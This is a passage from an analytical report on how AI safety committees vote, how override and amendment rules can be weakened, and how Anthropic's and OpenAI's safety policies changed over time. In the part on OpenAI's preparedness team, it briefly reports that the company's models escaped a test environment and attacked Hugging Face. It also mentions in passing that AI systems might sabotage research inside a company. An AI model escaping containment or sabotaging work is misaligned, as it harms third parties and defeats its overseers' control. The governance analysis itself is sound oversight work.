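With unanimous written consent, a committee can make a decision without meeting if every member agrees in writing. Delaware law allows this for boards and their committees unless the company's documents restrict it. The rule strongly protects against a bad release because any one of the four opponents can block it by refusing to sign. But members don't hear one another's objections, and those who sign last may see who has already agreed, which encourages the herding that the FDA tried to stop.

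Delaware also lets directors sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later. Under a similar rule, a safety committee member could approve a model before staff had finished testing it, although they could withdraw their consent before it took effect. A safety committee should accept only consents that members sign after receiving the final evidence.

Requiring unanimous consent is a poor way to *stop* a model. If each of seven members is independently reachable 90% of the time, all seven are reachable less than half the time. Even when everyone is reachable, any of the three team heads could block the stop by refusing to sign.

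A chair acting alone can quickly approve a release or block one. If the chair is also a team head, that person's vote alone can be enough to release the model. Many organisations require the committee to ratify such decisions at its next meeting, but refusing to ratify a release can't undo harm that has already happened or recover weights that people have downloaded.

OpenAI reserves its fast track for rare cases, such as a sudden change in its understanding of a model's safety. A launch date rightly does not qualify. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the urgent review, no minimum number of participants and no later check by the full group. It also doesn't specify what the chair and the company's leadership may do as an "immediate reaction". Tightening access to a model would clearly be allowed. Approving a new version because they consider it safer than the old one might be allowed too, even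 though that version could carry new risks.

### One person may stop a model but not release one

A charter can avoid much of this difficulty by making it easier to restrict a model than to release one. Any member could pause a release or expansion, or return a model to the last version the committee approved. Either step would lapse after 72 hours unless a full quorum voted to continue it. Releasing a model, or loosening its restrictions, would still need the committee's normal vote.

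Like the requirement for approval before release, this rule guards against the mistake that is harder to undo. Most real safety emergencies call for restricting something, so the rule also removes the best argument for letting a chair approve releases in an emergency.

Letting any one member pause a release would delay many safe models. With the earlier error rates, at least one of the seven members will wrongly object to a safe model in 79% of cases, which is as often as a unanimity rule would block it. But the pause lasts only three days unless the committee extends it, whereas a failed vote under unanimity can hold a model back indefinitely.

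An outvoted minority could still abuse the power to pause a release. Seven members taking turns could delay a model for three weeks without persuading anyone, so the charter should allow only one pause per model on the same evidence, whoever uses it. After the committee has voted, a member should need new evidence to pause the release. The team heads could also abuse the rule by staying away from the confirming meeting and letting the pause expire. If that meeting lacks a quorum, the pause should therefore continue until a second meeting.

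A more serious objection is that stopping a model isn't always safe. A hospital or a security team may depend on it, and the last approved version may contain the flaw that a new patch fixes. The rule should therefore exclude safety patches and let the person who pauses a model choose partial measures, such as closing access to new users. If it is unclear which option is safer, one person shouldn't decide alone, and three members could meet within hours.

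Members may also be too afraid to use their power to pause a launch. An employee who halts a launch worth millions of dollars and turns out to be wrong will worry about their job, even if the company has promised not to punish anyone. Giving the same power to a safety officer on a rota would make using it look more like part of the job. The company can also make a pause less disruptive by preparing a fallback, so that stopping a new model doesn't have to mean cancelling the launch. OpenAI did something similar before launching GPT-4o in 2024, according to a company representative quoted in the Sun Journal. Its leaders knew that time for testing would be tight, so they agreed to launch an earlier version, which the preparedness team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming.

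### Overriding the committee

An override differs from the other routes because the committee has usually already voted according to its own procedure. A rule can require whoever overrides the vote to give written reasons, notify the board or wait before acting.

Suppose all seven members attend and vote 3–4 against a release, and the chief executive decides to go ahead anyway.

| What the override rule requires | What happens to the model |
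|---|---|
| Nothing | The chief executive releases it that day |
| Written reasons | The chief executive writes a memo and releases it that day |
| Notice to the board within a week | The directors may learn of the release after customers have started using the model |
| Notice to the board before release | The directors have only as much time as the chief executive gives them |
| Notice, then a seven-day wait | The release goes ahead after a week unless the board stops it |
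| Notice, then the board's approval | The model waits until the board votes for release |

Written reasons are worth requiring because they make the chief executive take personal responsibility and leave a record that others can check against later events, though they don't delay anything on their own. The reasons should answer the committee's specific objections. If the four opponents doubted a test of the model's biological knowledge, for example, the chief executive should address that doubt rather than write about competition.

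OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of its recommendation. Appendix B doesn't require the chief executive to record why he rejected a recommendation. OpenAI does say that it will publish its reasoning for the deployment decision when it releases information about major deployments. (Whether a company should publish every override is a question about transparency to outsiders.)

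Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. They favour a direct channel between an ethics board and the board of directors, ideally with a dedicated risk committee. The safety committee's secretary should therefore send the notice to the board, with the vote, the dissents and the evidence attached. The chief executive can add a reply but shouldn't edit the rest.

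A waiting period gives the directors only a veto, so the chief executive benefits if they are absent or slow to act. Seven days may also be too short for directors to question the technical staff. For a high-risk model, requiring the board's approval is safer.

The voting model gives a rough estimate of the difference. If the chief executive can freely override a refusal, approval from either the committee or the chief executive is enough, and 38.8% of unsafe models get through, as calculated earlier. If an override also needs a majority of a five-member board whose directors make independent mistakes at the same rates, the figure falls to 16.9%. It rises back towards 38.8% if the directors tend to believe whatever the chief executive tells them.

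None of these conditions should apply when the chief executive wants to hold back a model that the committee has approved. Such an override is usually the cautious choice and can take effect at once. The exception is a safety patch, because holding back the new version may be riskier than releasing it.

Executives may try to avoid a strict override rule by not calling their decision an override. They could describe the model as a minor update or say that the lawyers have cleared it. The charter should therefore count any release that lacked the required committee approval as an override, whatever the company called it. If staff discover an override after launch, the company should return the model to its last approved version until the board has voted, unless that version is more dangerous.

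## How decision rules change without notice

A charter's strict rules on votes and overrides are of little use if someone can loosen them between releases. Companies have good reasons to revise their safety rules, since models change quickly and early drafts contain mistakes. A revision is a *quiet change* if the people who rely on the rule, who may be committee members, directors, staff or outsiders, don't hear about it in time to respond, even if nobody intended to deceive them.

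### What one added word can do

Suppose the seven-member committee's charter requires "a majority of members" to approve a release, which everyone reads as a majority of all seven seats. Someone tidying up the document changes the phrase to "a majority of members present". The quorum stays at four. The table uses the illustrative error rates and the example from earlier, in which three team heads want a release and four members oppose it.

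| Members present | Votes needed, all seats | Votes needed, members present | Team heads' best result, new wording | Unsafe models released, old wording | Unsafe models released, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3–4, blocked | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3–3, blocked | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3–2, released | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3–1, released | 0.8% | 8.4% |

The new word makes no difference when six or seven members attend, so the committee could work under it for months without noticing the change. If each member independently attends nine meetings in ten, attendance falls to four or five in about 15% of meetings. The team heads could never win a vote alone under the old wording, but under the new wording chance absences give them a majority in about 4% of meetings. A chair who chooses the date can make such a majority more likely.

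The change also has the advantage of cutting the share of safe models that the committee blocks, from 26.3% to 5.8% with five members present. Someone could propose it in good faith and call it a clarification, so the description of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

### Six routes and how to spot them

*Editing the text* is the easiest route to detect, because two dated copies of the charter will differ. The warning sign is a difference with no explanation in the change log.

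*Redefining a term* can change a rule's effect without changing its wording. The charter could keep "a majority of members" but define "members" as the people attending. An assessor should check glossaries, footnotes and appendices for changes even when the main rule reads as before.

*Reinterpreting a rule* changes how it works without changing its text. For example, the chair might rule that "members" always meant members present, and the secretary would then count votes that way. The change shows up when two votes with the same numbers produce different results. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO, and aimed to clarify them in the next update. Version 3.0 still leaves these judgements to the officer but drops the aim of clarifying the text afterwards.

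*Moving a rule to another document* can change who controls it without changing its wording. If the charter now refers to "the voting procedure in the staff handbook", management may later be able to change the threshold alone. A cross-reference that replaces a number or a name is a sign of this. In 2025, OpenAI moved a whole subject this way when it removed the risk of persuasion by models from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. OpenAI announced the move in the change log and gave reasons, but the framework's review procedure no longer covers that risk.

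*Replacing people* can change the result of a vote without changing the rule. If three team heads are outvoted 4–3 and a fourth then takes a safety member's seat, the team heads can win 4–3. Dissolving the team that supplies the committee's evidence is harder to notice, because the same members still vote, but with less information. Warning signs include new appointments or reporting lines shortly before a disputed decision, and committee papers that become less detailed or stop arriving.

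Repeated exceptions become a rule if nobody records them. The best check is to compare the number of releases staff logged with the number of approvals in the minutes. If there were ten releases and seven approvals, somebody should explain the other three releases.

A company can also say nothing about a change, announce it late, describe it too briefly for people to understand, or mention it only in a change log that few people read. Most documented cases involve at least some disclosure, but that may be because changes that companies hid successfully were never documented.

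### Anthropic's version history

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It also published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change, for some versions. The table covers the versions up to May 2026.

| Version | In force from | A notable change | How Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | Published the policy |
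| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Wider exception for matching competitors | In the text, but not in the change log |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Dropped a promise to define future tests in advance | In the change log, but not in the website summary |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the security standard | Change log, short website notice and redline |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the general pause commitment | Public post with reasons; no redline |
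| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Settled the meaning of the AI research threshold | Website explanation and redline |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave the trust more power over outside review | Website notice and redline |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | One-sentence website notice and redline |

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it admitted that it hadn't fully followed version 1.0. It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline and had replaced the tasks in its test of model autonomy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

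Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with more general requirements. Anthropic disclosed the lapses late, on the day it replaced the rules it had failed to meet. Still, outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay if Anthropic hadn't told them.

A quieter change in version 2.0 widened the circumstances in which Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions. Version 1.0 allowed this in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), version 2.0 also let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent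 protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

In version 2.2, the exception is in footnote 17. None of the eleven entries in the change log for version 2.0 mentions it, though Anthropic described them as only the most notable changes. Anyone could have read the footnote, but a reader who relied on the log wouldn't have known that Anthropic's main safety commitments had become easier to relax.

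In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It disclosed this in the change log, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. It committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its website summary, Anthropic calls the updates minor and mentions the new commitment, but not the promise it replaced.

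### A footnote eight days before a launch

Version 2.2 changed Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the standard had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

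The change was larger than it sounds because footnote 11 defines sophistication by access, not skill. An insider is "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not protect against an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the people the standard protects against, and only the footnote shows which employees are excluded.

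Anthropic put the new version into effect on May 14, 2025, and described it on its website as a "minor revision". It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time with the launch of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, eight days after the footnote changed.

An obvious criticism is that Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so because its view of the risk had changed or because its launch was too close, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

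In the change log, Anthropic defends the new rule but doesn't discuss its timing. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about many people using an unprotected model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly concerned about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stolen weights. The weapons argument is weaker than it looks because one thief could pass the weights on to many people.

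Anthropic disclosed the change, but with little notice. It published the new text, a redline and its reasons, and dated the website notice the same day as the change. Its policy at the time required it only to update the public version "before any changes take effect" and set no minimum notice period.

### The dropped pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 security standard for a model that needed it, the company would pause the training of any model at least as capable.

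Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
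- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall level of risk reduction.

Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it may still pause, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a public post on February 24, 2026, the day the new version took effect. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its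 own highest security level as "currently not possible".

The new policy adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund, who give their own views and not GovAI's, reacted fairly negatively at first. They think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world, but a report that admits high risk and then justifies the release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

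They became more positive on closer reading. The old exception for competitors already made the pause conditional, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. They conclude that being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise the company won't fulfill. They also welcome the regular Risk Reports, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

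Their case is persuasive on honesty, but it supports stating the exception clearly more than it supports weakening the rule. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors lagged, but now begins with weaker promises about future models, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also criticise Anthropic for not correcting the widespread impression that the pause was binding.

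Anthropic disclosed this change openly but not very plainly. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from implied pause commitments the biggest change in that version. Anthropic's announcement explains the reasoning at length without using the word "pause". The change log has two sentences, one of which refers readers to the announcement.

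The rewrite also changed several rules that got less attention:

- Under version 2.2, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.0 they share their decisions promptly *after* approving a Risk Report.
- Anthropic used to promise to publish a new version of the policy before it took effect. It may now publish on the same day.
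- Nuclear and radiological weapons disappeared from the risks that the policy covers. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text.

The first change, directors' loss of this advance notice, may matter most for a safety committee. Neither the announcement nor Williams and Freund's list of changes mentions it. The loss may have seemed a natural result of replacing reports on individual models with periodic ones, but an assessor who compared only the headline commitments would miss it.

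### OpenAI's decision procedure, line by line

OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, and replaced it on April 15, 2025. The basic chain of command stayed the same, but the directors' place in it changed.

| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The CEO or a designee | The CEO or a designee |
| Who makes the Safety Advisory Group's final decisions? | The chair | The chair |
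| Can the CEO act without the group? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the board reverse a decision? | Yes | Yes |
| Who appoints the group's members and chair? | The CEO or a designee, in consultation with the board | The CEO or a designee |
| What do directors receive? | Documentation without having to ask, each case sent to the CEO, and a monthly report | "Visibility into processes", and any reports they require |
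| Who prepares the evidence? | The Preparedness team | No named team |
| What must a proposal to change the framework contain? | The new wording, with evidence for and against | Not stated |
| Who checks the evaluations from outside? | Independent auditors, as often as the group decides or when the CEO or board asks | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and testing is feasible |
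| Are there safety drills? | Yes, with a recommended minimum of one a year | OpenAI "deprioritized" them |

In 2023 the group's chair had to send each case to the directors as well as the CEO, so the directors could see it before the CEO decided. The 2025 text doesn't require this, although OpenAI may have kept the requirement in unpublished documents.

Within a year of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic each removed from their public policies a rule that directors would be told about a decision before the company acted on it. Neither company listed the removal among the changes it announced.

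OpenAI's 2025 change log lists twelve "key changes". The entry on decision-making begins "Clarify the governance process" and summarises the advisory group's role. It doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped the monthly report, consultation with the board on appointments, and the rule that a proposed amendment must set out the evidence against it. Four of the twelve entries begin with "clarify", including one on OpenAI's exception for competitors' releases, which the 2023 governance rules didn't contain.

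The log did include some large changes. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower when staff reran the tests with mitigations in place. Under the 2025 rules, it can deploy a model with High capability if the advisory group finds the safeguards sufficient and the CEO agrees. OpenAI called the old approach "flawed" and wanted to assess each safeguard more thoroughly. The new approach may well be better science, but it replaces a score with a judgement, so it matters more who judges and who can object.

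### The testing commitment that was missing from the log

Soon after the new framework appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was "overall happy" with the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His complaint, reported in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, concerned fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. For instance, a bioterrorist who obtained a model's weights might train the model further on biology, so testing only the standard version could understate the danger.

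The two texts largely support Adler. In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no mitigations in place. In 2025 it committed to testing a version that rarely refuses requests, and to tailoring its methods to the access an attacker would have. In the 2025 text, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do "if the weights will be released". It is therefore no longer clearly required to test fine-tuned versions of models that it keeps on its own servers.

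OpenAI doesn't mention this reduction in any of the twelve log entries. In the closest one, it promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and refers to considering "a range of techniques", which a reader could easily take for a stronger commitment. However, OpenAI did keep a narrower version of the commitment, and the new wording was public from the first day.

OpenAI could plausibly defend the change, since fine-tuning a separate model for every danger takes time and most users can't alter the weights. But it didn't make that case in the log, and Obsolete's article contains no reply from OpenAI to Adler. When Obsolete asked about a different report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous".

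### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team have left the post without a prompt announcement. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the role without saying so publicly, and the press revealed the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, disclosed on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had taken a different job at the company three weeks earlier. A spokesperson also told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had led the Safety Advisory Group for two months and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

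Staff could find the arrangements just as hard to follow. One former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. Dent (2026) relayed the story on August 17 in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI closed the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team now had a view of all the risks.

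OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. When Constantin updated the story on August 18, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

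Constantin notes that both accounts agree the work was divided among senior staff. OpenAI disputes that this amounts to disbanding the team, which depends partly on what counts as a team. Specialists who report to one executive may cooperate closely or rarely see one another's results.

The 2023 framework required the team to run the evaluations, look for unknown risks and send a monthly report to the advisory group, the CEO and the board. The 2025 framework doesn't name the team or give it any duties, and its change log doesn't mention the removal. If OpenAI did disband the team in July 2026, it broke no rule in its published framework, because it had removed the relevant rules fifteen months earlier.

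An assessor could largely avoid arguing over the word "disbanded" by asking OpenAI for the last three sets of papers the advisory group received before August 2026 and the first three it received afterwards. If the later papers still combine evidence on every risk, and one person is still responsible for gaps between the specialists' areas, the reorganisation may have done little harm. If each specialist sends a separate report and nobody looks for dangers outside the listed categories, the group has lost something important, even if the team still formally exists.

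OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework could settle who has these duties. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, and the framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI announced this rewrite in advance, outsiders have more warning than they had in 2025. They should compare the new version with the old one themselves, starting with the requirement to halt and the rules on what directors receive.

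## Making decision rules hard to weaken

Suppose the charter of the seven-member safety committee requires five votes to approve a release but only four to amend the charter. If four members want to release a model and three object, the four can lower the approval threshold to four and then approve the model, perhaps at the same meeting. Unless the charter adds a delay or requires someone else's consent, the effective threshold is the lower of the two:

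effective threshold = min(votes to approve, votes to amend)

With the illustrative error rates used earlier, a committee that really needs five votes would release 2.9% of unsafe models, while one that needs four would release 12.6%. An assessor who read only the approval rule would underestimate this committee's unsafe releases more than fourfold.

The amendment rule matters as much as the approval rule. If a majority of those present can amend the charter and the quorum is four, the three team heads can lower the approval threshold to three by winning a 3–1 vote while three opponents are away, then approve the release themselves. If the charter is an internal policy that the chief executive can rewrite, the effective approval threshold is one person.

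The threshold for amending the committee's rules should be at least as high as the threshold for approving a model. There is a good argument for making it higher, because a mistaken amendment affects every later model, not just one as a mistaken approval does.

A high amendment threshold also has to apply to the clause that sets it. Suppose the charter requires five votes to approve a model and six to change that approval rule, but only four to change the amendment clause. Four members could lower the amendment threshold from six votes to four, then lower the approval threshold from five to four, and then approve the model. One sentence in the charter can prevent this by applying the six-vote requirement to the amendment clause too.

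Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code lets a company's certificate of incorporation require more votes from stockholders or directors than the law otherwise would. Section 242(b)(4) then prevents the company from changing that requirement without the same larger vote. A committee's charter gets no such protection automatically, so its drafters have to include a rule that any larger vote the charter requires can be changed only by that same vote.

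### Which voting rules survive their own use

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) asked in *Choosing How to Choose* which voting rules a group would keep if its members could vote to change them. Voters in their model don't yet know which proposals will come up, but they know how often they are likely to favour a change over the status quo. Someone who expects to favour most changes wants a low threshold for passing them, and someone who expects to oppose most wants a high one.

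A voting rule is *self-stable* if no alternative could win enough votes, under that same rule, to replace it. Barberà and Jackson also study *constitutions*, which pair a threshold for ordinary decisions with a separate threshold for changing that rule. They prove that every group has at least one self-stable constitution. But they call it "dangerously simplistic" to use one threshold for both purposes, because some groups have no self-stable rule of that kind.

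To apply the test to the safety committee, suppose the three team heads prefer that a release require four votes, the outsider and one safety member prefer five, and the other two safety members prefer six. Each member likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite.

| Votes needed to approve a release | Members who want fewer | Members who want more | Lowest amendment threshold that keeps the rule in place |
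|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | None |

The five-vote rule survives even if a bare majority can amend it, because the median member prefers it. The six-vote rule survives only if amendments need at least six votes, because five members find it too strict. No amendment threshold can protect the seven-vote rule, because all seven members would vote to change it. Entrenchment also has a drawback, as the first row shows. If amendments need five votes, the committee is stuck with a four-vote rule that a majority of its members consider too lax.

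These members choose between rules in general. On the day before a launch, however, they know which model is at stake and how everyone will vote, so each member will probably judge the threshold by whether they want that model released. The five-vote rule is then no longer safe from a bare majority. If the outsider favours this release, the outsider and the three team heads have a reason to lower the threshold, even though the outsider normally prefers five. A delay between the amendment and its first use can restore some of the uncertainty that Barberà and Jackson assume.

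### Who can change each document

The document that contains a rule usually determines who can amend it. The table uses Delaware's default rules where they apply.

| Document | Who can change it | What can make it harder to change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy, including most management committees' charters | Whoever issued it, often the chief executive | Limits that the issuer has accepted |
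| Safety framework | The company, by whatever procedure it has chosen | Consent from directors or an outside body |
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors at a valid meeting, which can mean three on a board with seven seats | A larger vote required by the bylaws or the certificate |
| Bylaws (section 109) | Stockholders, and also directors if the certificate gives them the power | A supermajority clause that covers itself |
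| Certificate of incorporation (section 242) | Directors propose a change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it | A supermajority requirement, which protects itself, and a separate vote for any class of stock whose special rights would suffer |
| Agreement with a public authority | Normally both sides | The authority's willingness to refuse |
| Outside trust | Depends on the trust agreement and the company's certificate | Consent from the trustees or from an unusually large share of stockholders |

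Moving a rule to a document that is harder to amend helps only if everything the rule depends on moves with it. If a company's bylaws require five votes for "high-risk models, as defined in the safety framework", whoever controls the framework can exempt a model from the vote by changing the definition instead of the bylaws.

A certificate of incorporation also gives little protection against people who control both the board and most of the votes. Its amendment procedure relies on directors and stockholders to check each other, so an assessor should find out whether the same people control both groups.

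### Anthropic's policy and the trust behind it

Anthropic lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). This is stronger than letting management amend its own rules, but consultation doesn't give the trust a veto.

Both the board and the trust must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors. If the trust refused, the board could delete the requirement for the trust's approval after consulting it, and the two officers could then approve the report under the new policy. By the effective-threshold argument, the trust can therefore block a report only if the board is willing to keep the requirement.

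The trust's main protection is its power to choose directors. Its four directors could together vote down any weakening of the policy. But with one of their seats vacant, as in October 2026, the three stockholder-elected directors could have changed the policy with the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, even if all three of the trust's directors objected. There is no sign that anyone planned this. The trust could have prevented it by filling the seat, but only if it heard about the proposal in time. The policy sets no minimum period between consulting the trust and voting, and a gap of 30 days would make the consultation much more useful.

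The trust's power to elect directors comes from a stronger document, Anthropic's certificate. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic first organised as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may pursue a stated public mission alongside stockholders' financial interests, and then added a special class of shares, Class T, which lets the trustees elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the company created these shares by amending its certificate when it closed its Series C funding round.

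Under the certificate in force before Anthropic's plans to go public, changing either the trust's powers or the amendment article itself required a special level of stockholder support, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on that version. Longterm Wiki, an online database whose entry an AI model checked, lists two ways to meet this requirement from November 2025 onward. One needs 75% of the founders' voting common stock, possibly with further conditions, and the other needs 85% of all voting power. The threshold rose as the trust gained its majority on the board, which made the trust harder to weaken.

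It is unclear how these provisions fit together. In the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentator reads the certificate as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the Class T stock exists, which could be forever, and says this reading "seems crazy". Delaware law also suggests this reading, because it gives a class of stock a separate vote on changes that would harm its special rights. But Anthropic has publicly described the stockholder supermajority as a failsafe that works without the trustees' consent. The commentator also found that the trust would get only five calendar days' notice before a transfer of stock with at least half the voting power, and would have preferred a 2% threshold.

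The people who hold the votes can substantially change even a well-protected document if they want to. Anthropic's planned share sale changes who those people are. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, just before the sale is completed Anthropic will issue Class F stock, which carries 50.1% of the vote, to a company the founders own. Other employees will receive Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters". Anthropic needed its existing stockholders to agree to this, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had asked them to approve the founders' special shares.

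Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the trust's protection depends on whether Anthropic's staff would refuse a request from the founders. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary Class A stockholders if no majority of founders agrees. Selling more Class A stock doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%.

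The founders' power can expire. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The whole process takes about 18 months. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

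### OpenAI's framework and its promises to two states

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework constrains the person who makes release decisions, but that person can also change any of its rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation. The same person then decides alone, as with a release, though the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI can rewrite its Frontier Governance Framework, but the Californian and European legal duties behind it remain until a legislature or regulator changes them. The company uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law, so its more ambitious promises are easier to withdraw.

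The Safety and Security Committee has a different kind of protection, which comes from commitments OpenAI made when it restructured in October 2025. It made them to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. The commitments keep the committee part of the nonprofit's board and preserve its power to halt a release. They also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

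An attorney general can investigate and go to court, which makes these promises much harder to drop than a paragraph in a framework. But notice is weaker than consent because it only gives the attorney general time to object, so the protection depends on whether the person in office cares enough to do so. An election may also bring in a successor with other priorities.

The commitments protect the committee's existence and its main power, but they don't appear to fix the number of votes it needs, which may be a weak point. Suppose all four members attend, halting a release takes three votes, and each member independently fails to object to an unsafe model 30% of the time. The committee would then let an unsafe model through 35% of the time. If the nonprofit's board required unanimity for a halt, that figure would rise to 76%. The board could describe the change as a supermajority requirement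 for serious decisions, and it's debatable whether OpenAI would have to report it as a significant change in governance. An agreement with a public authority should include the quorum and voting threshold, or at least require consent before the company changes them.

The nonprofit also has no stockholders to act as a second check. By default, a majority of all its directors can amend its certificate under section 242. The committee's authority over the company rests on a contract and a written consent, but neither is published, so outsiders can't tell who may amend them.

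### Replacing people instead of rules

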